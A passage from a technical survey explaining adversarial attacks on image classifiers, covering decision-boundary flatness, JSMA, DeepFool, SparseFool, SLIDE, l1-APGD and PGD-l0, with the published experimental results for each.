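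Fawzi and colleagues tested the prediction on 1,000 images for each of four networks. In random subspaces with one hundredth of the input's dimensions, the smallest perturbation they found was on average 1.10 times the flat-boundary prediction for LeNet on CIFAR-10, 1.05 times for LeNet on MNIST, and 1.04 times for two larger networks on ImageNet. Because κ is difficult to measure in high dimensions, they looked instead at two-dimensional slices of the boundary, each containing the shortest adversarial perturbation and a random direction. The boundaries looked nearly flat except where those with two different rival classes meet. The close match with the prediction is good evidence for flatness in random subspaces, but much weaker evidence about the few curved directions, which a random subspace mostly misses.

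Adversarial training reduces the boundary's curvature κ, but it also moves the boundary several times further away, which increases r. A flatter boundary therefore does not guarantee that the hyperplane is more accurate at the point where the attack crosses.

*Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) extended the theory to every lp norm from l1 to l-infinity. It replaced curvature with a condition that does not require a smooth boundary and so also suits ReLU networks. The boundary is locally approximately flat if, within some lp distance η of the image, it stays close to the tangent hyperplane at the boundary point nearest the image. Its distance from that hyperplane can be at most γ times the distance from the image to the boundary. If the boundary is exactly flat near the image, γ = 0, and for a linear classifier η is also infinite.

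Under this condition, the amount of random noise needed to change the prediction with a given small probability follows the same formula as for a linear classifier, within a factor of 1 ± γ. The theorem requires the boundary to stay nearly flat across a neighbourhood large enough to contain that noise, which extends far beyond the boundary's nearest point. For l1, if the normal vector points in a random direction, the noise must be roughly √(2d ln d) times as large as the smallest adversarial perturbation. This factor is about 220 for a CIFAR-10 image, ignoring constants that depend on the chosen probability.

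An experiment on VGG-19, an ImageNet network, matched the predictions for every tested value of p. A random draw from an l1 ball changes essentially every coordinate, some much more than others, although Franceschi and colleagues describe l1 noise as sparse. Sparse changes lie at the corners and low-dimensional edges of the ball, where a random draw almost never lands. The theorem holds even if the flatness condition fails for a few unlikely directions, so the results could match the predictions even if the boundary were badly curved along every coordinate axis.

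### Exactly flat pieces

ReLU networks have another kind of flatness. Inputs with the same pattern of active units form a polyhedron on which the network is linear, so the decision boundary consists of flat pieces that meet at kinks. *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models* (2021) notes that the gradient at x is perpendicular to the boundary piece in x's linear region. If that region contains no boundary piece, the gradient is perpendicular to the extension of a piece that lies elsewhere.

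*Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) gives a simple test of when treating the decision boundary as flat yields the exact minimum perturbation. It compares the lp distance from the input to the nearest edge of its linear region with the lp distance to the hyperplane where the region's linear formula puts the decision boundary. If the hyperplane is at least as close as the edge, the distance to the hyperplane is the true minimum for the whole network, because the hyperplane is exact inside the region and any decision boundary point outside the region is at least as far away as the edge. If the edge is closer, the smallest perturbation may lead outside the region, and the distance to the hyperplane is only an estimate.

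The nearest edge of the linear region, where some unit switches on or off, is usually very close to the input. The distance to each unit's edge can be estimated like the distance to the decision boundary, by dividing the unit's distance from its threshold by the length of its gradient. The nearest edge is at the smallest of these distances, so it tends to be closer when there are more units. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) derives a lower bound on the average distance to the nearest edge that is inversely proportional to the number of units, and finds that the actual distance stays comparable to this bound throughout training. *Effects of Data Geometry in Early Deep Learning* (2023) restates the result with a matching upper bound.

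The constant depends on the network and the scale of the inputs. If it were 1, a network with 100,000 units would have an edge about 0.00001 from a typical input. In the normally trained ResNet-50 above, the decision boundary was more than 0.1 away for about half of the images. A perturbation that reaches the decision boundary of a large network therefore probably crosses many regions, and the exactness test will rarely apply. *On the Expected Complexity of Maxout Networks* (2021) gives a lower bound on the average distance to the decision boundary, but a lower bound cannot show how many regions lie between the input and the boundary. The bound should carry over to ReLU networks with a different constant.

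A hyperplane can approximate the boundary well even when the linear regions are small. In a large network, one unit switching on or off may barely change the gradient, so the margin can stay close to linear across thousands of regions. *Scaling description of generalization with number of parameters in deep learning* (2019) reports evidence of this from ReLU networks with 938, 13,623 and about 6.4 million parameters. For 200 test points, the researchers divided the network's output by the length of its gradient to predict the distance to its boundary, then followed the gradient to find where the output actually reached zero. The prediction was usually good even for the smallest network and became more accurate as the networks grew. However, these inputs had only ten dimensions and lay between the boundaries of two similar classifiers, so the result may not hold for images or longer distances.

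### What about the coordinate axes?

All of these curvature measurements use l2 distance and directions that mix many coordinates. Sparse attacks move along a few coordinate axes, where none of these studies measured curvature. Their results still give a little information about the average curvature along coordinate axes, because the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries does not depend on the choice of axes. The average over all 3,072 coordinate axes of a CIFAR-10 image is therefore almost exactly the mean curvature.

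But a sparse attack chooses the coordinates that most affect the margin, and these may also have the most curvature. The 2017 measurements give some reason for concern, because Fawzi and colleagues found that the most curved shared directions looked like small striped patterns confined to one part of the image. Suppose such a pattern covers 5 × 5 pixels, or 75 coordinates. Its average squared overlap with each of those axes is 1/75, compared with 1/3,072 for a random direction, so its curvature would affect those axes about forty times as strongly.

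If 20 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image behaved like a random subspace, the smallest adversarial perturbation within them would be about 12 times as long as the unrestricted one, and the random-subspace theorem would require κr to be at most 0.0013. An attack that picks coordinates with large weights needs a smaller perturbation, which relaxes the requirement on κr, but the theorem doesn't apply to it because the coordinates aren't random.

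The missing curvature could be measured with existing mathematics. Paiton and colleagues project their curvature matrix onto a subspace, which for 20 coordinate axes means keeping the 20 corresponding rows and columns. The diagonal entries would show how the boundary bends along each axis, and the other entries would show how changes along different axes interact. However, this would describe the boundary only around one point, and changing even one pixel from black to white moves the image a large l2 distance. In the 2026 study, 98 of the 100 images crossed the normally trained network's boundary within about a seventh of that distance.

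## How do DeepFool and SparseFool turn a flat approximation into a sparse attack?

Attacks that change only a few pixels predate most of the curvature measurements above. According to *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, the earliest ones used greedy saliency methods, evolutionary search or relaxations of the l0 constraint. The best-known saliency method used derivatives to choose pixels but did not estimate the distance to the boundary. DeepFool added that estimate, and SparseFool combined it with the limits on pixel values to produce a sparse attack that runs quickly on large photographs.

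### JSMA: ranking pixels by their derivatives

The Jacobian-based saliency map attack, or JSMA, comes from *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015). It is a targeted attack, which means that the attacker picks the new class in advance. The Jacobian is the table of derivatives of every class score with respect to every coordinate. For each coordinate, JSMA takes two numbers from this table:

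- α, how fast the target class's score rises as the coordinate rises
- β, how fast the sum of all the other classes' scores rises

If α is positive and β is negative, raising the coordinate has both desired effects, and its saliency is α × |β|. Otherwise, its saliency is zero.

Very few single pixels pass both tests, so JSMA scores pairs of pixels instead. Papernot and colleagues give the example of one pixel with α = 5 and β = 0.1 and another with α = −0.5 and β = −6. Neither passes alone, but their sums, α = 4.5 and β = −5.9, give the pair a good score. JSMA sets the best pair to full brightness, removes both pixels from the search, recomputes the Jacobian and repeats, without ever undoing a change.

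Papernot and colleagues attacked LeNet on 30,000 MNIST digits, trying to get each digit misclassified as each of the other nine while changing at most 14.5% of its 784 pixels. About 97% of the 270,000 attempts succeeded, changing 32 pixels on average. In an online survey, people correctly classified 95% of unaltered digits, about 90% of digits with up to 14.29% of their pixels changed, and 71% of digits with more changed.

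Compared with the flat problem, this ranking seems to have two weaknesses. A margin involves one rival class at a time, but β adds up the derivatives of all the other classes, including those with no chance of becoming the predicted class. The ranking also ignores how far each pixel can change before it reaches the limit of its range. This matters little on MNIST, where most pixels are black and can rise to white, but more for photographs.

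Searching over pairs is the most serious practical problem, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of coordinates. An MNIST digit has about 307,000 pairs, a CIFAR-10 image has 4.7 million, and a 224 × 224 colour photograph has 11 billion.

### DeepFool: linearise, project, repeat

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, used the margin as well as its gradient. Their attack looks for a small l2 perturbation and does not aim at any particular class. It repeats four steps:

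1. At the current point, compute the margin m against each rival class and its gradient w.
2. Divide each margin by the l2 length of its gradient. This gives the estimated distance to each rival's hyperplane, and the attack picks the nearest.
3. Move straight to that hyperplane, which means adding −(m / ‖w‖²) w, where ‖w‖ is the l2 length of w.
4. Stop if the predicted class has changed. Otherwise, return to step 1 from the new point.

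One round gives the exact answer for a linear classifier. When the boundary is curved and there is a single rival class, the procedure is a form of Newton's method, which finds where a function reaches zero by following its tangent.

Suppose that after the attack has moved a distance t, the margin is 1 − 2t + 0.5t², which reaches zero at t = 0.586. At the start the margin is 1 and falls at a rate of 2, so the first step goes to t = 0.5, where the margin is still 0.125. The slope there is −1.5, so the second step goes to t = 0.583, where the margin is about 0.003. In this example, further steps would get closer to the boundary but never cross it. DeepFool therefore multiplies the final perturbation by 1.02, which is enough here to change the class after two steps.

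Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that DeepFool usually needed fewer than three steps. On LeNet trained on CIFAR-10, its average perturbation was 3.0% of the image's length. An earlier attack that solves a series of optimisation problems needed 3.9% and took more than 7 seconds per image, compared with 0.22 for DeepFool. The fast gradient sign method, which changes every coordinate by the same amount in a single step, needed 13%. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the fast gradient sign method, because it used one step size for all images, large enough to change the class of 90% of them, and so could not take a smaller step on images that needed less.

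DeepFool is not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation, as its inventors acknowledge. The smallest l2 perturbation must meet the decision boundary at a right angle, since otherwise sliding its endpoint along the boundary would shorten it. *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) checked this by comparing the direction of DeepFool's perturbations with the normal vector at their endpoints, and found that the two did not line up. Each step follows the gradient at a different point, so the total perturbation need not be perpendicular to the boundary at the end. The endpoint is close to the boundary, but it is not necessarily the boundary point closest to the image.

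### l1-DeepFool and the clipping failure

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also extended DeepFool to other norms by replacing the l2 norm of the gradient with the dual norm. The l1 version seems well suited to sparse attacks because each step changes only the coordinate with the largest weight, so an attack that finishes in 20 steps changes at most 20 coordinates.

Modas and colleagues tried it on VGG-16, an ImageNet network. It changed the predicted class almost every time and altered only 0.037% of the pixels on average, or about 19 in a 224 × 224 image. But many of the new values were impossible, because the formula lets a pixel become far brighter than white. Clipping the values to the valid range reduced the success rate to 13%.

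The same thing happened in the earlier three-coordinate example, where the clipped l1 step closed only a sixth of the margin. Dense attacks rarely have this problem, because they change almost every coordinate slightly and few of the new values fall out of range. A sparse attack relies on large changes to a few coordinates, and clipping removes much of each change.

Clipping after every step instead of once at the end did not help either, probably because the attack gets stuck. A coordinate that has reached its limit may still have the largest weight at the next step, so the attack pushes it again and clipping cancels the move. To make progress, the attack has to keep track of which coordinates have reached their limits.

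### SparseFool

SparseFool, the attack that Modas and colleagues built to solve this problem, works in passes. Each pass has four steps:

1. Run l2-DeepFool from the current point to find a point on the boundary, x_B.
2. Compute the normal vector w at x_B from the gradients of the two classes that meet there.
3. Find the smallest l1 change that takes the current point to the hyperplane through x_B while keeping every coordinate in range.
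4. Stop if the predicted class has changed. Otherwise, start a new pass from the new point.

SparseFool uses the dense perturbation from DeepFool only to locate the boundary. In his doctoral thesis, *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*, Modas (2022) derives the hyperplane used in step 3. The two classes have almost equal scores at x_B, so the margin there is close to zero. The first-order approximation around x_B therefore keeps only the gradient term, and the approximate boundary is the set of points x where w · (x − x_B) = 0.

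l1-DeepFool takes the gradient at the current point and extrapolates to the boundary, whereas SparseFool takes the gradient at x_B, a point on the boundary, so its hyperplane should match the real surface well near there. Finding x_B requires a complete DeepFool run in every pass, but that usually takes only a few steps.

Step 3 is the box-constrained problem from the flat case, and SparseFool solves it one coordinate at a time. The solver takes the coordinate with the largest |w_i|, moves it as far as needed to reach the hyperplane, then clips it to its allowed range. If the point is still short of the hyperplane, that coordinate is at its limit, so the solver excludes it and moves on to the coordinate with the next largest |w_i|.

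In the three-coordinate example, the solver pushes the first two coordinates to their limits and then moves the third partway. This greedy order is optimal for l1 on a single hyperplane, by the exchange argument.

### Why one pass often fails

A single pass often doesn't change the image's predicted class. The hyperplane touches the boundary at x_B, but the sparse solution usually lies elsewhere on the hyperplane, where the boundary may have curved away.

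Suppose only two coordinates matter, and x_B is 0.4 away from the image in the first and 0.3 in the second, an l2 distance of 0.5. If x_B is the nearest boundary point, the normal vector is parallel to the line from the image to x_B, so the first coordinate has the larger weight. The smallest l1 change that reaches the hyperplane moves only that coordinate, by 0.625, and ends 0.375 away from x_B. If the boundary has a curvature of 1 and bends away from the image, it lies about 0.07 beyond the hyperplane there, so the altered image has not crossed it.

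The sideways distance is usually much greater in a real sparse attack. A full change to one colour pixel moves the image by 1.7, far more than the usual distance to the nearest boundary point, so almost all of the movement is parallel to the hyperplane. Over that distance, even a curvature of 0.05 would shift the boundary by about 0.07. The curvature studies found that the boundary near natural images tends to bend away from them. If this also holds along sparse directions, a pass will fall short more often than it overshoots.

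A second pass starts where the first one ended. If that point is closer to the boundary, the next sparse step can be shorter, and the new hyperplane is more likely to be accurate where the step ends.

### What λ trades

SparseFool's main parameter, λ, controls how far beyond the estimated boundary each pass aims. The solver's hyperplane goes through x + λ(x_B − x) instead of x_B. With λ = 1, the target is on the estimated boundary, and with λ = 3, it is three times as far from x. DeepFool's factor of 1.02 is a similar but much smaller overshoot.

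Modas and colleagues varied λ on 4,000 ImageNet images with Inception-v3. Values close to 1 gave the sparsest perturbations, but the attack took more passes and failed more often. With larger values, it needed fewer passes, sometimes only one, but changed more pixels. By default, the attack uses λ = 3 and gives up after 50 passes, which is why it can fail.

The flat case shows why a larger λ makes the perturbation less sparse. Suppose the margin is 1 and each coordinate can close 0.5 of it before reaching its limit. The solver changes two coordinates if λ = 1 and six if λ = 3. In a real image the increase may be steeper, because the solver uses up the coordinates with the largest weights first. A large λ therefore helps the attack cross a curved boundary, but it changes more pixels than necessary when the boundary is flat.

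### The original experiments

Modas and colleagues tested SparseFool on the 10,000-image test sets of MNIST and CIFAR-10 and on 4,000 ImageNet validation images. They set λ to 1 for MNIST and 3 for CIFAR-10, and compared the attack with JSMA and the one-pixel attack.

*One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) introduced an attack that needs only the class probabilities and makes no assumption about the shape of the decision boundary. The search starts with 400 random candidates, each specifying the position and colour of one pixel. In every generation, it combines existing candidates into 400 new ones, and a new candidate replaces its parent if it works better. The search runs for at most 100 generations, which takes about 40,000 queries to the network. On the original CIFAR-10 test set, Su and colleagues changed the predicted class of 23% to 35% of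 images with one pixel, depending on the network. Modas and colleagues extended the attack to every image by starting with one pixel and adding more until it succeeded.

The table gives the median number of changed pixels, converted from the percentages that Modas and colleagues report, and the average time per image.

| Dataset and network | SparseFool | JSMA | One-pixel attack |
|---|---|---|---|
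| MNIST, LeNet | 13 pixels, 0.14 s | 38 pixels, 0.66 s | 74 pixels, 310 s |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-19 | 11 pixels, 0.34 s | 23 pixels, 6.3 s | 1.5 pixels, 103 s |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 13 pixels, 0.69 s | 40 pixels, 8.7 s | 2 pixels, 167 s |

SparseFool succeeded on at least 99.9% of images in all three cases. It changed fewer pixels than JSMA and ran faster, especially on CIFAR-10, where JSMA has many more pairs to search. However, the comparison put JSMA at a disadvantage, because JSMA needs a target class and Modas and colleagues picked one at random for each image. They counted any change of class as a success, and SparseFool could move each image toward a nearby class.

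On CIFAR-10, the one-pixel attack changed a median of two pixels, against 13 for SparseFool, but was about 270 times slower. On MNIST it was slower and also changed far more pixels. Its evolutionary search probably works poorly when the attack needs many pixels, since changing 74 grey pixels already means optimizing 222 numbers. Because the attack was so slow, Modas and colleagues ran it on only 100 images, which makes its medians less certain than SparseFool's. The gap on CIFAR-10 is still too large to be explained by the sample size.

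On ImageNet, both rival attacks were too slow to run. SparseFool succeeded on every image for four networks, changing a median of 0.14% to 0.29% of the pixels and taking 5 to 10 seconds on average. On VGG-16 the median was 0.18%, or about 90 pixels. l1-DeepFool needed only about 19 pixels on the same network when their values could fall outside the valid range, so keeping the image valid meant changing several times as many pixels. The comparison is rough because 19 is a mean and 90 is a median.

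Modas and colleagues compared SparseFool with a random baseline instead of the rival attacks. In each colour channel, the baseline randomly selected as many values as SparseFool's median for that channel and set each to either 0 or 255. This changed the predicted class of only 10% to 18% of images. The result shows that the choice of pixels matters a great deal, but random selection is easy to beat, so the comparison is little help in judging how close SparseFool comes to the minimum.

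Another test narrowed the valid range to a limited distance around each original value, which makes the changes harder to see. On 100 ImageNet images, the number of changed pixels fell as the limit grew to about 25 of the 255 levels, then stayed roughly constant. If the boundary were flat, raising the limit further should keep reducing that number. The plateau may occur because larger changes take the image beyond the region where the hyperplane is accurate, which would cancel the benefit of a higher limit.

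The perturbations were mostly specific to the network under attack. When Modas and colleagues applied perturbations made for one ImageNet network to another, the predicted class changed for 8% to 28% of images. In photographs of animals, the changed pixels often clustered around the head for all three networks tested, but their arrangement differed between networks.

Modas and colleagues also attacked a ResNet-18 that they had adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 with l-infinity perturbations. The attack still succeeded on every image, but the median number of changed pixels almost doubled, from 13 (1.27% of the image) to 25 (2.44%). They describe this change as slight, and 2.44% is still a small part of the image.

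The attack also ran faster on this network, taking 0.3 seconds per image instead of 0.69. In his thesis, Modas attributes this to the flatter boundaries of adversarially trained networks, which make the linear approximation more accurate. A more accurate approximation could speed up the attack by reducing the number of passes, but the running time alone is not enough to confirm this explanation.

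### Where SparseFool gives up optimality

On CIFAR-10, the one-pixel attack found much sparser perturbations than SparseFool did. Modas and colleagues attribute the gap to solving an l1 problem instead of the l0 problem, and they accepted it in exchange for speed. As with a flat boundary, the solver can change several coordinates that are already almost at their limits.

The solver also treats every colour channel as a separate coordinate, although sparsity is reported in pixels. Once it has changed a pixel's red value, it could change the green and blue values without increasing the pixel count, but it does so only if their weights are large enough. A solver designed for pixels would rank all three channels together.

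The choice of boundary point causes a further loss. DeepFool looks for the point nearest in l2, but the shortest sparse perturbation may cross the boundary somewhere else or lead to a different class, as in the earlier example with "dog" and "ship". *Revisiting DeepFool* showed that DeepFool does not reliably find even the nearest point in l2.

SparseFool also never moves back towards the original image. Each pass minimises the change from the current point, without counting the changes made by earlier passes. Suppose the first pass changes five pixels but not the class, and the second pass starts where the gradient is different and changes three others. The result has eight changed pixels, even if changing the last three alone would have been enough. The attack stops as soon as the class changes, without checking whether it can restore any pixels. Croce and Hein's fast adaptive boundary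 (FAB) attack later added a pull towards the original image at every step.

Later studies roughly reproduced SparseFool's CIFAR-10 results but found attacks that change fewer pixels. *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* measured a median of 12 pixels for SparseFool on CIFAR-10, and *GreedyFool* (2020) measured 13, in line with the original figures of 11 and 13. The first paper also tested CornerSearch, which uses only the class scores. CornerSearch needed a median of 2 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 7 on MNIST, where SparseFool needed 12. On 5,000 ImageNet images, the GreedyFool attack needed a median of 27 pixels, about a third of SparseFool's 80.5.

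## How does the linear step work when the size of the change is fixed in advance?

DeepFool and SparseFool look for the smallest change that reaches the boundary, whereas a fixed-budget attack looks for the most damaging change within a set budget ε. The usual method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly steps in the direction that most increases the network's loss. If a step leaves the allowed set, PGD projects the result back to the closest allowed point in l2 distance. The loss is normally cross-entropy, the measure of error that training reduces. With two classes, the loss rises exactly when the margin falls, so its gradient g points in the opposite direction to w and ranks the coordinates by absolute value in the same order.

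For an l1 budget, the linearised problem is to choose the δ that maximises g · δ subject to ‖δ‖₁ ≤ ε.

The best step has the same shape as the smallest change that reaches a hyperplane. Without range limits, the whole l1 budget therefore goes to the coordinate with the largest |g_i|.

### Moving many coordinates at once

One such step is enough for a linear classifier whose inputs have no range limits. On a real network, PGD must repeat the step, changing one coordinate each time. No coordinate of an image can move by more than 1, so using the full budget of 12 means changing at least 12 coordinates, which takes at least 12 steps even if every choice is right. Adversarial training often runs the attack for only 10 or 20 steps.

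Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, solved this with an attack called SLIDE, short for sparse l1 descent. Each step works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient and ignore any coordinate that is already at the edge of its range and would have to move past it.
2. Keep the coordinates whose |g_i| is above a chosen percentile, such as the top 1%.
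3. Move all of them by the same amount, each in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project the total change back onto the l1 ball, the set of changes whose l1 size is at most ε.

Tramèr and Boneh ran SLIDE for up to 1,000 steps on undefended MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. With a suitable percentile, it reached a much higher loss than PGD with one-coordinate steps. In their tests on five CIFAR-10 networks with a budget of about 7.8, robust accuracy under SLIDE was within two percentage points of that under EAD, a slower attack that solves an optimisation problem for each image.

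The percentile matters a great deal. In *Mind the Box*, Croce and Hein ran SLIDE for 100 steps with five settings and a budget of 12. These are the results for a CIFAR-10 network trained against l-infinity changes:

| Coordinates moved per step | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 3 | 34.0% |
| 9 | 23.6% |
| 31 | 14.2% |
| 92 | 17.0% |
| 307 | 59.4% |

Moving three coordinates at a time makes the network look more than twice as robust as moving 31 does. Moving 307 makes it look even more robust, probably because much of the allowed change goes to coordinates with little effect. Of the twelve networks tested, the default of 31, or 1% of the coordinates, was best for eight, 92 was best for three, and 3 was best for one.

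### The best step inside the box

SLIDE moves many coordinates at once because moving one at a time is too slow. Croce and Hein showed that the range limits give a more principled reason. They maximised g · δ over the changes that satisfy both the l1 budget and the range limits, and found that the best step takes the coordinates in decreasing order of |g_i|, pushing each to its limit until the budget runs out. Finding the smallest l1 change with range limits involves the same order, but stops when the margin reaches zero.

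The earlier three-coordinate example had weights of 5, 4 and 3 and room of 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0. With a budget of 0.5, the best step is (0.1, 0.3, 0.1), which lowers the margin by 2.0. Ignoring the box and clipping the step afterwards lowers the margin by only 0.5, as before.

The number of coordinates the best step changes depends on how far each one can move before it reaches 0 or 1. Croce and Hein calculated the average number for an image whose values are random and uniform between 0 and 1. Each coordinate can then move 0.5 on average, so a total change of ε takes about 2ε coordinates. The exact average is slightly higher because the last coordinate usually doesn't move all the way to its limit. For ε = 12, it is 24.67.

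They also proved a simple lower bound. The proposition and its proof give it as (⌊3ε⌋ + 1)/2, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down, but a sentence in the main text has −1 in place of +1. The proof supports the plus sign. Any ε coordinates have total room of at most ε, so the step always needs at least about that many. The total room of n coordinates is equally likely to fall above or below n/2, so each further coordinate up to about 2ε is needed at least half the time. The average is then at least roughly 1.5ε, and the formula gives 18.5 for a budget of 12. The figure of more than 2ε is a numerical result for usual budgets, not the proved bound.

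Unlike uniformly random images, MNIST digits consist mostly of values that are 0 or 1. Each of these coordinates can move either by 1 or not at all in the direction the step needs, so the best step changes only about ε coordinates.

### Projecting without wasting the budget

After a step, the attack has to return to the allowed set. Projecting onto the l1 ball alone is simple. It shrinks every coordinate's change by the same amount, or to zero if the change is smaller than that, with the amount chosen so that the total is ε. SLIDE does this and then clips the result into the box. Clipping reduces some changes further, and SLIDE never uses the freed budget on other coordinates.

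Suppose the budget is 0.7 and a step has proposed changes of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3, but the first coordinate has room for only 0.1. The two methods give:

| Method | Amount subtracted | Result | l1 size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project onto the ball, then clip | 0.35 | (0.1, 0.15, 0) | 0.25 |
| Project onto the ball and box together | 0.1 | (0.1, 0.4, 0.2) | 0.70 |

The exact projection also subtracts a common amount and clips, but the amount is set so that the changes add up to ε after clipping. Croce and Hein showed how to find this amount by sorting, in time proportional to d log d, which is about the same as projecting onto the ball alone.

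They also proved that projecting and then clipping never ends further from the original image in l1 distance than the exact projection, and ends strictly closer under mild conditions. This shortcut therefore makes it hard to reach the points that use the full budget, where the most damaging changes usually are. In a simulation with random images and gradients, the gap between the two methods was largest for steps that moved fewer than 50 coordinates, a range that includes SLIDE's default of 31. The exact projection stayed on the surface of the l1 ball, while the shortcut landed far inside it.

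### l1-APGD and its gains

Croce and Hein built these ideas into l1-APGD, an adaptive form of PGD. It starts by moving a fifth of all coordinates, or 614 for a CIFAR-10 image, because the theoretically best step moves only about 25 at a time and would be slow with only 100 iterations. At regular intervals, it counts the coordinates changed in the best perturbation so far and sets the next steps to move two thirds of that number. When the count stops falling, the attack also shortens its steps. Towards the end, the steps move around 2ε coordinates on average, although the algorithm does not enforce this.

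The stronger version runs the first 30% of its iterations with a budget of 3ε and the next 30% with 2ε, then projects the result onto the real allowed set and continues from there. It starts with larger budgets because the best points tend to lie on the edges and corners of the allowed set, which are hard to find directly but lie inside the larger balls.

With 100 iterations and a budget of 12, l1-APGD gave lower robust accuracy than SLIDE on 11 of the 12 CIFAR-10 networks, by 1.4 to 11.7 percentage points. On those 11 networks, it also beat every other attack tested, including EAD with nine times as many iterations. The exact projection alone improved SLIDE only slightly, so most of the gain probably comes from adapting the steps and starting with larger budgets.

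Croce and Hein then combined four attacks into l1-AutoAttack, which needs no tuning. It runs l1-APGD with two losses, the minimum-norm FAB attack, and Square Attack, which uses only the network's scores and tries random square patches. The table gives robust accuracy on 1,000 test images for four of the networks.

| Training of the network | SLIDE | l1-APGD | l1-AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against l1 changes | 66.6% | 61.3% | 60.3% |
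| Against l1, l2 and l-infinity changes | 53.2% | 49.7% | 46.5% |
| Against l2 changes | 35.1% | 30.2% | 26.9% |
| Against l-infinity changes | 14.2% | 8.0% | 4.9% |

The SLIDE and l1-APGD figures come from a single run of 100 iterations, whereas l1-AutoAttack uses many times more computation. Even with ten restarts, SLIDE only reduced the l2-trained network's robust accuracy to 30.6%. Another network's creators had reported a robust accuracy of 59.6%, but its robust accuracy was 7.6% under l1-AutoAttack.

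The twelfth network had a defence that makes its gradients uninformative, and a better linear step cannot help when the gradient is misleading. A single run of l1-APGD left its accuracy at 41.4%, while Square Attack, which needs no gradients, lowered it to 20.2%, and the full ensemble to 16.9%.

### The l0 version: keep the best k pixels

PGD also works with an l0 budget if there is a way to project onto it. *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* introduced this version, called PGD-l0. Each iteration takes an ordinary gradient step that can change every pixel, then keeps the changes to the k most useful pixels and resets the rest to their original values.

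Projecting onto a non-convex set is often hard, but the method from the flat case still works here. It clips every pixel into range, keeps the changes to the k pixels with the largest gains, and resets the rest. A pixel's gain is how much changing it, instead of resetting it, reduces the squared distance to the proposed image. This squared distance is a sum with one term per pixel, so the gains are independent and sorting them finds the best k pixels. If two pixels tie for the last place, there are two equally close projections, which cannot happen with a convex set.

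The length of the step affects which pixels are kept, because the gain measures distance rather than effect on the margin. Suppose the step would change a grey pixel by a, and the pixel has room to change by u. If a is at most u, the gain is a², and the pixels with the largest weights are kept. If a is far larger than u, the gain is u(2a − u), or nearly 2au. Since a is proportional to |w_i|, this ranks the pixels by |w_i| × u_i, the order that solves the flat l0 problem exactly. In the three-coordinate example with k = 1, a short step keeps the first coordinate, which can close only 0.5 of the margin, and a very long step keeps the third, which can close all of it.

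Short steps can also keep the attack stuck on the same pixels. Suppose k = 1 and the attack has already changed pixel A by 0.3. Pixel B now has a larger weight, but each step moves it by only 0.1. B's gain is 0.01 and A's is at least 0.09, so the projection resets B to its original value, and the next step starts from there. B can replace A only if a single step moves it further than A's total change. An l1 projection can also reset small changes to zero, but it lets a growing change take over the budget gradually.

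The original tests used 20 iterations and ten random restarts. On an ordinarily trained MNIST network with a budget of 15 pixels, PGD-l0 reduced robust accuracy to 3.6%, compared with 9.2% for CornerSearch and 41.2% for SparseFool. On CIFAR-10 with 10 pixels, robust accuracy was 7.0% under PGD-l0, 2.2% under CornerSearch and 57.0% under SparseFool. On larger photographs, with a budget of 100 of 50,176 pixels, PGD-l0 succeeded on 39.3% of images, the lowest rate of the three, compared with 64.0% for CornerSearch and 49.4% for SparseFool, though that test covered only 89 images.

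*Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) calls this direct use of PGD suboptimal for l0 budgets. The trap described above is probably one reason. Zhong and Liu designed Sparse-PGD as a stronger replacement.

### Do l1 attacks need large changes?

Without range limits, the linear model puts the entire l1 budget into one coordinate, and adding the limits still favours a few large changes. However, *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* points out that l1-AutoAttack finds non-sparse perturbations that SLIDE misses. Shirian and colleagues tested whether large changes are needed by capping the change to each coordinate.

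They applied three attacks to six ordinarily trained networks, two each for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The attacks were l1-APGD, SLIDE and FMN, a minimum-norm attack that adjusts its budget as it runs. The l1 budget was 4 for the CIFAR images and 20 for ImageNet. They tried six caps, from 64/255 down to 2/255, and after every step projected the perturbation exactly onto the set allowed by the budget, the cap and the box together. For each of the 18 pairs of attack and network, they picked the tightest cap that kept at least 95% of the attack's uncapped success.

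The chosen caps ranged from 2/255 to 32/255, with a median of 8/255. At these caps, the largest change to any coordinate fell by a median of about 80%, while the attacks kept a median of 97% of their success. For example, l1-APGD on an ImageNet ResNet-50 succeeded on 89.0% of images without a cap and on 85.0% with a cap of 4/255. Using the full l1 budget of 20 under that cap requires changing at least 1,275 coordinates.

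The selection rule guarantees at least 95%, so the 97% is less informative than it looks. The more important result is that such tight caps met the rule at all. This result depends little on the threshold. Requiring 90% instead of 95% leaves the median cap at 8/255, and requiring 99% raises it to 32/255.

A capped attack might have used less of its budget, so Shirian and colleagues reran l1-APGD and SLIDE without a cap, giving each image exactly the l1 size that the capped attack had used. They measured spread by dividing the squared l1 size by the squared l2 size, which gives n when a perturbation changes n coordinates equally. For l1-APGD, the median fell from 90 with the cap to 37 without it on CIFAR-10, and from 1,770 to 215 on ImageNet. The cap therefore spread the change more widely, but even without it the attack was far from a one-coordinate solution.

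The uncapped attacks were imperfect baselines. On an ImageNet vision transformer, l1-APGD succeeded on 63.5% of images without a cap and on 78.8% with a cap of 32/255. Every capped perturbation is also allowed without the cap, so the uncapped search must have missed many successful ones. Relative to the 78.8% rate, the chosen cap of 4/255 kept only 85% of the success on that network. SLIDE's baseline was also weakened because its uncapped runs used the old projection, while its capped runs used the exact one. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, however, the share of success that the cap kept was still about 96% when l1-APGD had five restarts and FMN had five times as many steps.

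### Networks with adversarial training

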